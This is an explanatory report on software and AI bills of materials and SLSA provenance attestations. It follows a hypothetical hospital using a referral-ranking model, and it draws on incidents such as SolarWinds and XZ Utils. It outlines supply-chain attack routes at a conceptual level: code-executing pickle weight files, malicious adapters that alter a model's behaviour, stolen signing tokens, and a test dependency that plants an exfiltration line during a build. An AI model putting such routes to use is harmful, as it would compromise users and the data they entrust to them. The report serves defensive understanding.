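# Software bills of materials and provenance attestation for AI systems: what they prove and where a compromised build pipeline defeats them

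## How software and AI models are built, published and documented

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and the relations between them. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets and training details. A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source, build service and steps that produced a particular file. Governments, buyers and AI developers use these documents as evidence that nobody has tampered with a product. They need such evidence because developers now assemble products largely from parts that strangers wrote, and the finished file passes through several organisations' machines before anyone runs it. This whole path is known as the software supply chain.

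### From source code to a user's machine

Suppose a company of twelve people has trained a language model to read referral letters and rank them by urgency. It publishes a client package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Other programs use this small library to send letters to the model and read back the ranking. The company also publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on Hugging Face, a public registry for AI models. A hospital installs the client package in its booking system and the weights on a server inside the hospital, so that patients' letters never leave the building.

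The client package starts as source code in a repository, a store of files that keeps the history of every change. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, defines source as whatever people directly wrote or reviewed, and traces a product no further back than that. Much of the code the hospital will run comes from outside the company's repository. Instead of writing their own code for opening network connections or reading dates, the company's programmers listed existing packages in a file. These packages are called dependencies, and each has dependencies of its own.

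When the company releases a new version, a build pipeline turns the source code into an artifact, the finished file that users install. The pipeline is a series of automated steps, usually run on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions. In SLSA's model of a hosted build, the customer triggers a run and supplies a few parameters, such as which version of the source to use. The service's control plane, the part outside the customer's control, fetches the first inputs and starts a build environment. The customer's own steps then run in that environment and may do anything, including download more packages from the internet. Code from a dependency can therefore run alongside the company's own code during the build. The pipeline uploads the finished artifact, an archive file, to npm with a credential that proves its right to publish under the company's name.

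When a developer at the hospital runs a single command, npm's install program downloads the client package and everything it depends on. Any of these packages may carry an install script, a set of commands that runs on the user's machine during installation. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for that machine, but they also let a malicious package act before anyone starts the program it belongs to. npm ran dependencies' install scripts automatically until July 2026, when version 12 began to block them unless the user allows them. GitHub, which owns npm, described the change in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

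Every stage uses two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so two copies with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A hash alone doesn't show who made the file. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file, but the signature doesn't show whether the file is safe to run.

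### The parts of an AI system

The weights that the hospital downloads come out of a longer chain. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, a proposal for a stricter kind of AIBOM, list the components that such a chain has to keep track of. With the application added, they come to this:

- training data, the text, images or records from which the model learned, including any smaller datasets that the developer used to refine it later;
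- training code, the software that runs the learning process;
- weights, the numbers that training produces, in one or more large files;
- serving libraries, also called inference software, which load the weights into memory and run the model;
- the application that people use, here the hospital's booking system.

Developers build training code, serving libraries and applications from ordinary software packages. For *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face. The applications' requirements files, which list the packages a Python project needs, named 6,089 libraries, counting each version separately. Those libraries depended on 2,773 more. The researchers found 1,229 known problems for libraries, 325 for models and 18 for datasets. The differences partly reflect how problems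 are recorded, since libraries have public vulnerability databases, while the researchers had to search users' discussions for problems with models and datasets. An attacker who can add malicious code to a popular library can reach an AI system that uses it without altering the system's model.

Weights are less like ordinary software, but they too now reach users through something much like a package registry. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that Hugging Face holds more than two million models. Some weight files can also run code. Python's pickle format, which the widely used PyTorch library has relied on for saving models, lets a file execute arbitrary commands as it loads, much as an install script does. The paper follows one model that a security scanner had flagged for this, a small text-sentiment classifier. It had been downloaded over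 655,000 times, 449 code repositories referred to it, and other developers had built 24 more models from it. The flag does not prove an attack, but the case suggests how widely a single file can spread.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a model, can change the model's behaviour without altering the base weights. A hospital that checked only the hash of the main weight file would not detect the adapter.

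AI systems differ most from other software in how hard it is to find out what went into them. Ma and colleagues could read libraries straight from the dependency files, but for models and data they depended largely on what uploaders had chosen to write. Of the 3,859 applications, 2,008 named the models they used and only 308 directly mentioned a dataset. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Hugging Face metadata can name a model's licence, its training datasets and the base model it derives from. The accuracy and completeness of that metadata depend on the person who fills it in.

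### Three documents and what people use them for

Buyers use an SBOM to learn what is in a product and, above all, whether any of it has a known flaw. Safronov and colleagues report that the idea comes from manufacturing and that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised it for software in 2018. SBOMs are useful when a common component turns out to be vulnerable. In 2021 a severe vulnerability, Log4Shell, was found in Log4j, a logging library that a great many products contained, and attackers kept exploiting it for years afterwards (Enyedi, 2026, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*). An organisation with SBOMs for all its software can search them for Log4j, while one without them has to ask every supplier or take the programs apart.

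An AIBOM serves the same purpose for a model. It records the base model the developer started from, the training data, and the code and settings used in training. This matters to the hospital because developers often fine-tune, which means training an existing model further on their own data. Of the models that Ma and colleagues examined, 42.8% rely on other models. If the twelve-person company fine-tuned an existing model, the hospital is also relying on the work of whoever trained that model, and it may never have heard of them. Many developers already publish a model card, a page describing a model's training, uses and limits. Safronov and colleagues object that model cards are self-reported and come with no check on whether the data or the weights have changed since.

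With a provenance attestation, the hospital can check whether a particular file came from the source code and build pipeline it should have come from. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, tied to that artifact by its hash. A provenance attestation identifies who or what built the file, by what process and from which inputs. SLSA grades build services in three levels by how well they protect builds and their provenance from tampering. SLSA's documentation compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on food, SLSA's rules to the food-safety standards that make the label believable, and provenance to the factory's stamp on the packet. The comparison holds as long as the build pipeline has not been compromised.

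### Where an attacker can stand

SLSA lists nine points between a software producer and a user where something can go wrong, with a real example for each. Four points are enough for most purposes.

An attacker who tampers with source code changes what everyone else will treat as genuine. Intruders did this to PHP, a programming language for websites, when they broke into the project's own server and inserted two malicious changes. An attacker can also be given access by the project. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, a contributor to a small compression tool gradually won the trust of the volunteers who ran it, gained the right to change its code, and planted a backdoor that would have let an outsider run commands on Linux machines. Enyedi cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on the tool's libraries. The attacker hid the payload in test files and altered the build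 scripts to assemble it, so build services that had not been compromised produced the backdoored software.

An attacker who compromises the build corrupts the process that turns source code into an artifact, without changing the source. Reviewers can read every line of the company's repository and find nothing wrong, because the malicious change exists only in the built file.

An attacker who targets publishing needs neither of these, only a credential that allows them to upload new versions. In the attack on Codecov, a maker of software testing tools, the attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in the online storage from which users downloaded it directly. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in 2025 using similar stolen credentials.

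The last position is between the registry and the user. Many organisations fetch packages from a mirror, a copy of the registry that somebody else maintains. One researcher showed the danger by running mirrors of several popular registries, and each mirror could have served altered packages. The hospital can defend itself against a bad mirror by comparing the file's hash with one from a source it trusts. This check does not help if its developer mistypes the package's name and installs an attacker's lookalike package from the registry, because the file will match the hash listed for the lookalike.

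### SolarWinds

The best-known attack from inside the build process hit SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the chronology. The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, entered the company's network as early as January 2019. They first inserted harmless test code into Orion, then began inserting a backdoor in February 2020. SolarWinds unknowingly offered the infected updates for download from late March to early June. On a customer's machine, the malicious file lay dormant for about two weeks before collecting information. A security firm found the first evidence only in November 2020.

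CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a second program, which inserted the backdoor. It ran on the company's build server and checked every second for Microsoft's build tool. When it found the tool running, it read the tool's memory to see whether the tool was building Orion. If so, it compared one source file with the version it expected, so that replacing the file would not break the build, and then substituted a doctored copy just before the compiler read it. When the build finished, it restored the original. The attackers had also switched off compiler warnings around their own lines, because an unexplained warning might have made a developer curious.

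SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update, and that the intruders exploited fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims, according to GAO.

These customers would have found little warning in the usual evidence. The updates came through the official channel with the company's valid signature. An SBOM for the infected version would have listed the same components as one for a clean version, because the attackers had altered one of SolarWinds's own files and added no outside package. A provenance attestation from that build server could have named the correct repository and builder but still been wrong about what the compiler read. SLSA's higher levels therefore require protections in the build service that make it harder for an attacker to forge provenance or to stay on the machine from one build to the next.

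The attack nevertheless did much to make these documents a matter of government policy. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which GAO describes as prompted in part by SolarWinds. The order (Federal Register, 2021) directed the Commerce Department to issue guidance on secure software development and the White House budget office to make agencies follow it when they buy software. The guidance was to cover giving purchasers an SBOM for each product, keeping accurate data on the origin of code and components, attesting as far as reasonably possible to the origin and integrity of open-source components, and using administratively separate build environments. The last measure comes closest to addressing what went wrong at SolarWinds, but it concerns how a supplier runs its build server, which a customer cannot check by reading a list of components.

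## What a provenance attestation proves, according to its specification

Customers cannot inspect a supplier's build server, so they rely on the record it makes. How far they can trust that record depends first on who can sign it.

### Signing with an identity instead of a stored key

Traditionally a developer signs releases with a secret key and keeps it for years. A thief who copies the key can sign as the developer until every user has learned to distrust it, and a new user has trouble finding out which public key is the right one to begin with. Sigstore, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, replaces the stored key with a proof of identity. People call the method keyless signing, although it does involve a key, which exists only for a moment. When the twelve-person company releases version 2.4.0 of its client package from GitHub Actions, the steps are these:

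1. The pipeline asks the build service for an identity token, a short-lived credential in a format called OIDC (OpenID Connect). The token contains the repository and the workflow, which is GitHub's term for the file of instructions that the pipeline follows.
2. A signing program in the pipeline creates a new pair of keys in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
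3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate binding the public key to the identity in the token. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
4. The program signs a statement about the package and throws the secret key away.
5. The program sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but allows nobody to alter old ones. Rekor adds the time.

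Months later, a developer at the hospital runs a checking tool on the package. The tool tests the signature with the public key in the certificate, compares the identity in the certificate with the expected one, confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, and checks for proof that the log contains the entry. The certificate expired long ago, but the timestamp in the log shows that it was valid when the pipeline used it.

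This arrangement leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, but an attacker can still steal the token from a running pipeline. Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as proof of identity, so the attacker can use it to obtain a genuine certificate in the company's name. The signature then appears in the public log, where the company could notice it. Sigstore's *Security model* says that long-term trust in the log depends on somebody monitoring it, and Sigstore assumes in its account of keyless signing that signers do. But a twelve-person company isn't required to monitor the log, and an entry made with a stolen token looks like any other entry from the same workflow. Companies that build from private repositories can't detect the theft this way at all. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* explains that GitHub signs for them with its own copy of Sigstore, which has no transparency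 log.

### The signed statement

The pipeline signs a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for verifiable claims about the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies one or more files, and a predicate, which contains a claim about them. SLSA defines the predicate for build provenance. For the client package, with cut-off hashes and with plain names in place of the web addresses that real statements use, it might look like this:

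```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement, version 1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "referral-client 2.4.0",
    "digest": { "sha512": "9f3c..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "referral-company/client",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v2.4.0",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
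      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "name": "referral-company/client",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "7ab1..." }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "GitHub-hosted runner" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run 5120",
        "startedOn": "2026-11-03T09:14:00Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The hash under `subject` ties the statement to one exact file. The name beside it is mainly for human readers. `_type` and `predicateType` identify the formats so a program can parse the rest.

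`buildType` identifies the general procedure, here an ordinary GitHub workflow, and `externalParameters` holds the values that whoever started the build could choose. SLSA treats these values as untrusted and requires users' tools to check them. If someone built the package from an unreviewed experimental branch, or ran `debug.yml` instead of `release.yml`, `externalParameters` would record that choice.

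`resolvedDependencies` lists files that the build fetched. The first is usually the commit, a snapshot of the source code identified by a hash. The rest may be missing, because SLSA requires only "best effort" on completeness, even at its highest build level. A build that downloaded four hundred packages could produce the statement above, with its single entry, and still comply.

`builder.id` identifies everything that must be trustworthy for the record to be true. Under SLSA, this includes the build service's hardware, its software and the people who run it. The `metadata` entries are optional and help an investigator find the logs of the build.

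The service controls these fields with one exception. SLSA allows the build steps themselves to report the hash of the finished file. The specification defends this with the example of an attacker who runs a build in `evil/my-package` and falsely reports the hash of a well-known good package as its output. The attacker gains nothing, because the statement still contains the wrong repository and a user's tool will reject it. This defense doesn't work against hostile code inside the company's own workflow, because the statement then contains the right repository.

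Registries differ in the kind of statement they publish. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares five of them. npm and PyPI, the registry for Python packages, both support trusted publishing, in which a pipeline uploads with its identity token instead of a maintainer's password or stored key. Both can show an attestation whose certificate identifies the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. npm's attestation is SLSA provenance, as in the example. PyPI's is usually a publish attestation, which has an empty predicate. It ties the file's hash to the workflow that uploaded the file but does not describe a build.

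A PyPI workflow could therefore upload a file that somebody had compiled on a laptop and obtain a valid publish attestation. An npm workflow could do much the same, because SLSA counts copying a file as a build. But npm's provenance would identify a commit and a set of parameters, so someone could test it by building that commit again. npm also lists the publishing account for every release, while PyPI identifies a publisher only for uploads with an attestation.

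### What a successful check establishes

A valid signature proves little until the user compares the attestation's contents with expected values. An attacker can build a malicious package on GitHub from their own repository and receive a valid attestation for it. Under SLSA, the checking tool therefore has a list of builders that its owner trusts, with a level for each. The tool checks the signature and the hash, looks up the builder in that list, and then compares the repository, build type and parameters with the values expected for that package name.

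The company can publish the expected values, or the registry can store them. In some systems, the package's name is the address of its repository, so the name identifies the expected source. If none of these options is available, the tool can accept the first version it sees and raise an alarm if a later version's values differ, but this doesn't protect users if the first version came from an attacker.

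When the check succeeds, the hospital can draw this conclusion:

A provenance attestation proves that the file with a given hash came from a specific run of a specific workflow on a specific version of the source, if the signature is valid and belongs to the expected workflow, the builder recorded the build accurately, and nobody outside the build could interfere with it.

The hospital's tool can check only the signature. It cannot check whether the builder is honest and isolates its builds, because that depends on the company's data centres and staff. Under SLSA, someone should regularly assess build services against its requirements and publish the results, and the tool's list of trusted builders records the outcome. Even SLSA's highest level does not protect against a malicious insider at the build service.

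Accurate provenance does not show that an artifact's source or dependencies are harmless. SLSA does not cover careless programming or producers who intend harm, and in the XZ Utils case an uncompromised build service would have generated accurate provenance for a build that contained the backdoor. A package's SLSA level is also independent of its dependencies' levels. In the event-stream attack, which SLSA cites, an attacker who controlled a small dependency published a malicious built version of it without changing its source. Provenance for the product that included it would still have been accurate.

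Provenance can also be correct that an artifact came from a particular run even if that run executed code that nobody at the company meant to execute. The SLSA project acknowledges this in an analysis of a 2026 attack. Provenance identifies the builder, source and parameters, and a build service can record all three correctly while an intruder's code affects the result.

Finally, an attestation is not evidence that anyone approved the release. SLSA describes provenance as a claim that a build produced an artifact, and that claim does not cover whether anyone published the artifact or intended to. A trial run on the release tag could produce a statement just like the one above. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) generalises this point in a proposal for controlling the work of AI coding agents. Each source of evidence has a fixed list of properties it can establish, and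 the system rejects any claim outside that list. A signed SLSA attestation can establish how a build happened, but not that the product meets its requirements, that a person with authority agreed to release it, or that it is safe.

### Build levels and whom they ask users to trust

The conditions about honesty and isolation are where SLSA's levels come in. Level 0 means that a package meets none of the requirements. The definitions in SLSA's *Build* for the other three come to this:

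| Build Level | What the build service must do | What it takes to forge the provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance, which may be unsigned and incomplete | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Run the build on a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance itself | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep signing secrets away from the build steps | Exploiting a weakness beyond most attackers' abilities |

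Level 1 catches mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that isn't in the official repository. Level 2 protects the file after the build, because altering either the file or its provenance breaks the match between them. According to SLSA, this level deters people who have something to lose, such as employees who risk being fired. Level 3 concerns tampering during the build and is intended for most software releases.

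As part of isolation, Level 3 requires that no build can plant "false entries into a build cache used by another build", reach "any secrets of the build platform", or "influence the build environment of a subsequent build". These guarantees must hold even between two builds of the same project.

A build cache stores finished pieces of earlier builds so that later ones run faster. SLSA describes an attacker who compiles a project's login code with a setting that makes every login succeed. If the cache identifies the result only by the hash of the source file, the next legitimate build from the same source will use the attacker's version. The rule on secrets covers the key or identity with which the service signs provenance. The rule on later builds exists because services used to run one build after another on the same machine. An attacker could replace `make`, a common program for running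 builds, so that somebody else's later release would be built with the attacker's version.

Attackers used a poisoned cache and a stolen identity token against the TanStack packages in May 2026. The attack led to a dispute over which SLSA level the packages had reached. According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2.

At SLSA Level 2, the build service signs the provenance, but the environment in which the build runs belongs to the service's customer. According to SLSA, users at this level trust each developer, since a developer who can influence the pipeline can compromise the build. In practice, users also trust the developers of every package that the pipeline loads while building, because the pipeline runs code from those packages. At Level 3, users trust the service to keep the provenance accurate whatever the developers do. The service's control plane must generate or verify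 every field of the provenance except the hash of the output, and the build steps must not be able to access the signing secrets.

GitHub's attestations reach Level 2 by default. For Level 3, GitHub tells projects to generate them in a reusable workflow, a shared file of build instructions that many repositories can call. The shared workflow builds and signs separately from the workflow that calls it, so a developer on the client package can change the package's source but can't insert a command between compilation and signing. GitHub's instructions also give the calling workflow permission to request identity tokens, so a valid GitHub signature alone does not show that the shared workflow built the package. A user's tool therefore needs to check the certificate for both the shared workflow's address and the source repository, which are in separate fields.

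Anyone who can change the shared workflow can change every build that uses it. According to SLSA's analysis, this route shifts trust from individual developers to whoever controls that file. A bank with a separate build team benefits considerably, because the people who write its payment software can no longer alter how it is built. In a company of twelve, the same two people may well maintain both the software repository and the workflow repository. They could still tamper with a build by editing the workflow file, and the attestation would still show Level 3.

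SLSA limits Level 3 to ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". Even a perfectly isolated build service will run a bad build as written. A build may also send part of its work to an outside machine that the service does not control.

### Evidence about the source

Since build provenance begins with a commit, it has nothing to offer on how that commit came about. SLSA's first draft covered source code, version 1.0 dropped it, and version 1.2 brought it back as the Source Track, which SLSA (2025) put out for final comments in November 2025. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

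- Level 1 requires a version control system, such as Git.
- Level 2 requires a history that nobody can rewrite, with source provenance: a record, made at the time of each change, of who made it and which controls were in force.
- Level 3 requires the system that hosts the source to enforce the organisation's own rules continuously, for example that every change must pass its tests.
- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

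Rules must be enforced continuously, so if the company switches one off, even for an afternoon, its claim to have enforced that rule restarts from the next change made under it. Level 4 might have stopped the attack on SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, in which a contractor with access to the repository added a change that redirected money to the contractor. It would have been weaker against the XZ Utils attacker, who had become a trusted person. The rules also let an organisation exempt trusted robots from review, including Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies. A malicious new release of somebody else's package could therefore enter a repository through an unreviewed update, even if the repository has an excellent record.

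A user who wanted all this evidence would have to collect source and build attestations for the product and each of its dependencies. SLSA offers a shortcut called the verification summary attestation, in which a verifier checks the evidence against a policy and signs the result. The summary must contain the verifier's identity, the address of the policy, a pass or fail result, and the level reached. It may also include a count of dependencies at each level. Suppliers can use summaries to keep the details of their pipelines secret, which some have legal reasons to do. If the hospital accepted a summary, it would be relying on the verifier's competence and on a policy it may never have read.

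SLSA (2025) gives an example summary showing that one commit of sigstore-js, Sigstore's JavaScript library, passes at Source Level 3. A user can connect such a summary to a build by checking that the same commit hash appears in the build provenance. Summaries also contain the address of what the verifier checked, and the user's tool must compare it with the package that the user asked for. Otherwise an attacker can substitute a malicious package that has its own genuine summary, and everything else will match.

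### The same release, built twice

Suppose the company's pipeline builds version 2.4.0 of the client package without incident. It fetches commit `7ab1...`, downloads the dependencies, runs the tests, packs the files into an archive and signs the provenance. The hospital's tool finds the right repository, workflow and builder in the provenance, and accepts the package.

Now suppose that an hour before the release, an attacker had published a new version of a small library that the company uses only to format its test results. The company's dependency file accepts any recent version, so the source code does not change. The pipeline fetches the same commit and loads the new library to run the tests. Once loaded, the library adds one line to the client package that will send a copy of every referral letter to a server the attacker controls. The tests pass, and the pipeline packs the altered files,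 computes the hash of the archive and signs. SLSA's list of threats includes this route, in which a component loaded only for testing injects a backdoor into the finished file.

| Part of the attestation | Clean build | Compromised build |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | `referral-company/client` | `referral-company/client` |
| Commit | `7ab1...` | `7ab1...` |
| Workflow and tag | `release.yml`, `v2.4.0` | `release.yml`, `v2.4.0` |
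| Builder | GitHub-hosted runner | GitHub-hosted runner |
| Hash of the package | `9f3c...` | `e07d...` |

The signature and the log entry also differ, but only because they cover the hash, and both are valid. Every value the hospital's tool compares with an expected value is identical.

The changed hash will not alert the hospital either, because the hospital sees only one of the two packages and can compare `e07d...` only with the attestation, which contains the same hash. To know that the hash should have been `9f3c...`, somebody would have to build the same commit elsewhere with clean dependencies and get the same bytes.

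Build Level 3 would not have prevented this attack, because the company's own build requested the library and the service fetched and ran it as instructed. The library did not come from another build or steal a signing key. A complete list of dependencies would have recorded the library's new version, but SLSA does not require a complete list, and the entry would have looked like a routine update until someone discovered what the library did. Level 3 would have helped if the attacker had used a poisoned cache or stayed on the build machine until the next release.

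### Thompson's compiler

The obvious remedy is to require provenance for the test library and every other build tool too. Ken Thompson showed where this leads in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in 1984.

Thompson wrote about the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to build each new version. Thompson first added a few lines to the compiler's source that recognised the Unix login program and inserted a secret password when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have found those lines. Thompson then added a second set of lines, which recognised when the compiler was compiling a new copy of itself and inserted both sets into the copy. After building this version once, Thompson could delete both sets from the source,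 and the working compiler would still insert them into every compiler that anyone built with it.

Every field in the provenance for one of those later compilers would be accurate. The source was official and clean. The builder could be honest, its builds perfectly isolated, and its list of dependencies complete, including the previous compiler with its correct hash. The fault came from that previous compiler, whose source was also clean, and so on back to a single build that no record covers. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted tools.

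SLSA treats compilers and other build tools as artifacts whose provenance should be checked before use. This works well when an attacker has recently replaced a tool. In SLSA's example, a doctored copy of `tar`, a program for packing files, adds a backdoor to every program it packs, but it fails the check because its hash or its builder is wrong. However, each tool was built with earlier tools, and the specification says users will almost always need a rule for when to stop checking, because they eventually reach "the compiler's compiler's compiler", which has no provenance.

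## What a bill of materials records, according to its specification

SLSA lets a build service omit most of a build's dependencies from the provenance, so a hospital that wants to know what is inside the client package also needs an SBOM.

### The core fields

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* is the nearest thing to an international definition of an SBOM. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published it on July 29, 2026 with two other US agencies and 15 foreign ones. It replaces a US list from 2021 and creates no new legal requirements.

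The definition has 17 data fields. Nine describe the list itself: its author, the author's signature, its version and timestamp, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool that made the list, and its "generation context", meaning the stage at which the tool ran. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and dependency relationships.

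Ten of these fields are new, including the hash. Under the 2021 version, a list could comply by giving a component's name, version and supplier, without tying the entry to a particular file.

The 2021 version also required only a product's direct dependencies. CISA now wants every component, including the dependencies of dependencies. The aim is that a hospital, for example, can conclude it is safe from a new vulnerability if the affected component isn't in its SBOM. One missing entry can make that conclusion wrong, so SBOM authors must mark any information they lack as unknown and separately indicate if they are withholding information.

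Two of the definitions leave relevant gaps. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another needs in order to operate. The client package runs without the library that formats its test results, so its SBOM can omit that library, even though a malicious version could alter the package during the build. An SBOM may also exclude files that aren't code, which a supplier could reasonably take to include model weights.

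Most SBOMs use either SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a format from the Linux Foundation, or CycloneDX, a format from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. A CycloneDX file can label each part of the list as complete, incomplete or unknown, and can record who supplied each piece of information. It can also describe the build, listing the intended steps separately from the steps that a tool observed. A pipeline can put the whole file inside an in-toto statement, the same signed wrapper that holds SLSA provenance, which ties the list to one artifact by its hash.

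### Models, datasets and training

CycloneDX records a model as a component of type `machine-learning-model`. The model's entry can name the models it derives from and can include a model card with its task, architecture, test results and known limits. Each dataset is also a component, and the model's entry refers to it. People call a CycloneDX file with such entries an ML-BOM.

CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives a complete example for an imaginary text-to-speech model. The example names the base model and the training dataset, reports an error rate of 3.2% with a confidence interval, and states that the model performs much worse in languages other than English. But it contains no hash for the model, the base model or the dataset, although the format allows them, and it gives the dataset's version only as `SNAPSHOT`. If a supplier copied the example unchanged, buyers would have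 to take every line on trust.

SPDX has two sets of extra fields, the AI profile and the Dataset profile. According to the SPDX AI Working Group, the AI profile covers a model's architecture, training, performance and dependencies, and the Dataset profile covers the data's origin, collection and processing. The group's short example, for a sentiment classifier, includes the energy the model uses for each prediction.

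Few of these fields are compulsory. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* add only two requirements for each model: the licence its producer declares and the licence the SBOM's author concludes is correct. The field defined in SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* is a single free-text string, so it accepts either a careful account of the data and algorithms or just "trained on public data".

### The G7's minimum elements for AI

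CISA's July document adds no fields for AI. It refers readers to *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). CISA published that text jointly with agencies from the other six G7 countries, in collaboration with the European Commission. The group worked on it from August 2025 to February 2026, and the agencies published it on May 12, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

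That announcement, ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), refers to "minimum requirements". The official text is more careful. Its elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation, although some countries' laws may separately demand the same information. They supplement the ordinary SBOM fields, and there are 50 of them in seven clusters:

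| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list's author, signature, tool and generation context |
| System | 9 | Components, data flows, intended area of application |
| Models | 13 | Hash, producer, predecessor models, training methods, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash, origin, collection method, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, link to a hardware list |
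| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

A supplier can fill several of these elements with a link. For training methods, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group suggests linking to documentation such as a model card. A signature on the bill of materials covers the link but not the page's contents, so the supplier could later rewrite the page without invalidating the signature. The group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but chose not to list it separately.

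### Measured and declared entries

Some of the 50 entries are measured, meaning that a tool computes them from the artifact or the machine, so anyone with the same file can repeat the measurement. Examples are hashes, the number of parameters in a model and the packages installed on a server. Other entries are declared, meaning that they depend on what a person reports. These include the sources of the training data, the training method and the intended use.

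A single line in a bill of materials can contain both a measurement and a declaration. A dataset's hash is a measurement that identifies the dataset exactly, but the claim that the model learned from this dataset and no other is a declaration.

Even automatically filled fields may contain unverified claims. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial product that fills in some fields automatically and lets users edit others. For models that customers train on JFrog's own platform, it uses the training job's logs, which record what happened. For outside models, it copies details from the registry, which may be whatever the uploader typed.

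CISA describes the author's signature as assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. It treats accuracy and completeness as separate properties, which need other checks and fall outside its minimum elements. Suppose the company writes in its AIBOM that it trained the model only on letters from patients who had consented, and signs the file. The hospital can later prove that the company made this statement, which would be useful in a dispute. The signature doesn't show that the patients consented, because the signing program only hashes the statement and doesn't check it against the consent forms.

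### An AIBOM for the hospital

The company's AIBOM might look like this in CycloneDX, with shortened hashes and with the serving library and most other packages left out:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-03T09:16:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "build" }],
    "component": {
      "bom-ref": "system",
      "type": "application",
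      "name": "referral-ranking",
      "version": "2.4.0"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "client",
      "type": "library",
      "name": "referral-client",
      "version": "2.4.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-512", "content": "9f3c..." }]
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "dates",
      "type": "library",
      "name": "date-reader",
      "version": "3.1.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-512", "content": "c05a..." }]
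    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "weights",
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "referral-model",
      "version": "1.3",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41d8..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "open-base-model",
          "version": "3"
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
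          "task": "rank referral letters by urgency",
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "letters" }]
        },
        "considerations": {
          "technicalLimitations": ["Untested on letters about children"]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "letters",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "Consented referral letters, 2019-2024"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "system", "dependsOn": ["client", "weights"] },
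    { "ref": "client", "dependsOn": ["dates"] }
  ],
  "compositions": [
    { "aggregate": "incomplete", "assemblies": ["system"] }
  ]
}
```

The `lifecycles` field records the stage at which the list was made, in this case during the build. The `pedigree` field names the base model that the company fine-tuned. The `compositions` field marks the list as incomplete, so the hospital knows that a component may be present even if the list omits it.

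| Entry | Where it came from | Can the hospital check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A tool computed it from the file | Yes, by computing it again |
| `date-reader` 3.1.0 | A tool read it from the installed packages | Usually, by scanning the client package |
| Base model | A developer typed it | Only by comparing the two sets of weights, which is specialist work |
| Training letters | A developer typed it | No, because the letters are confidential |
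| Untested on children's letters | A developer typed it | No, though the hospital can run tests of its own |

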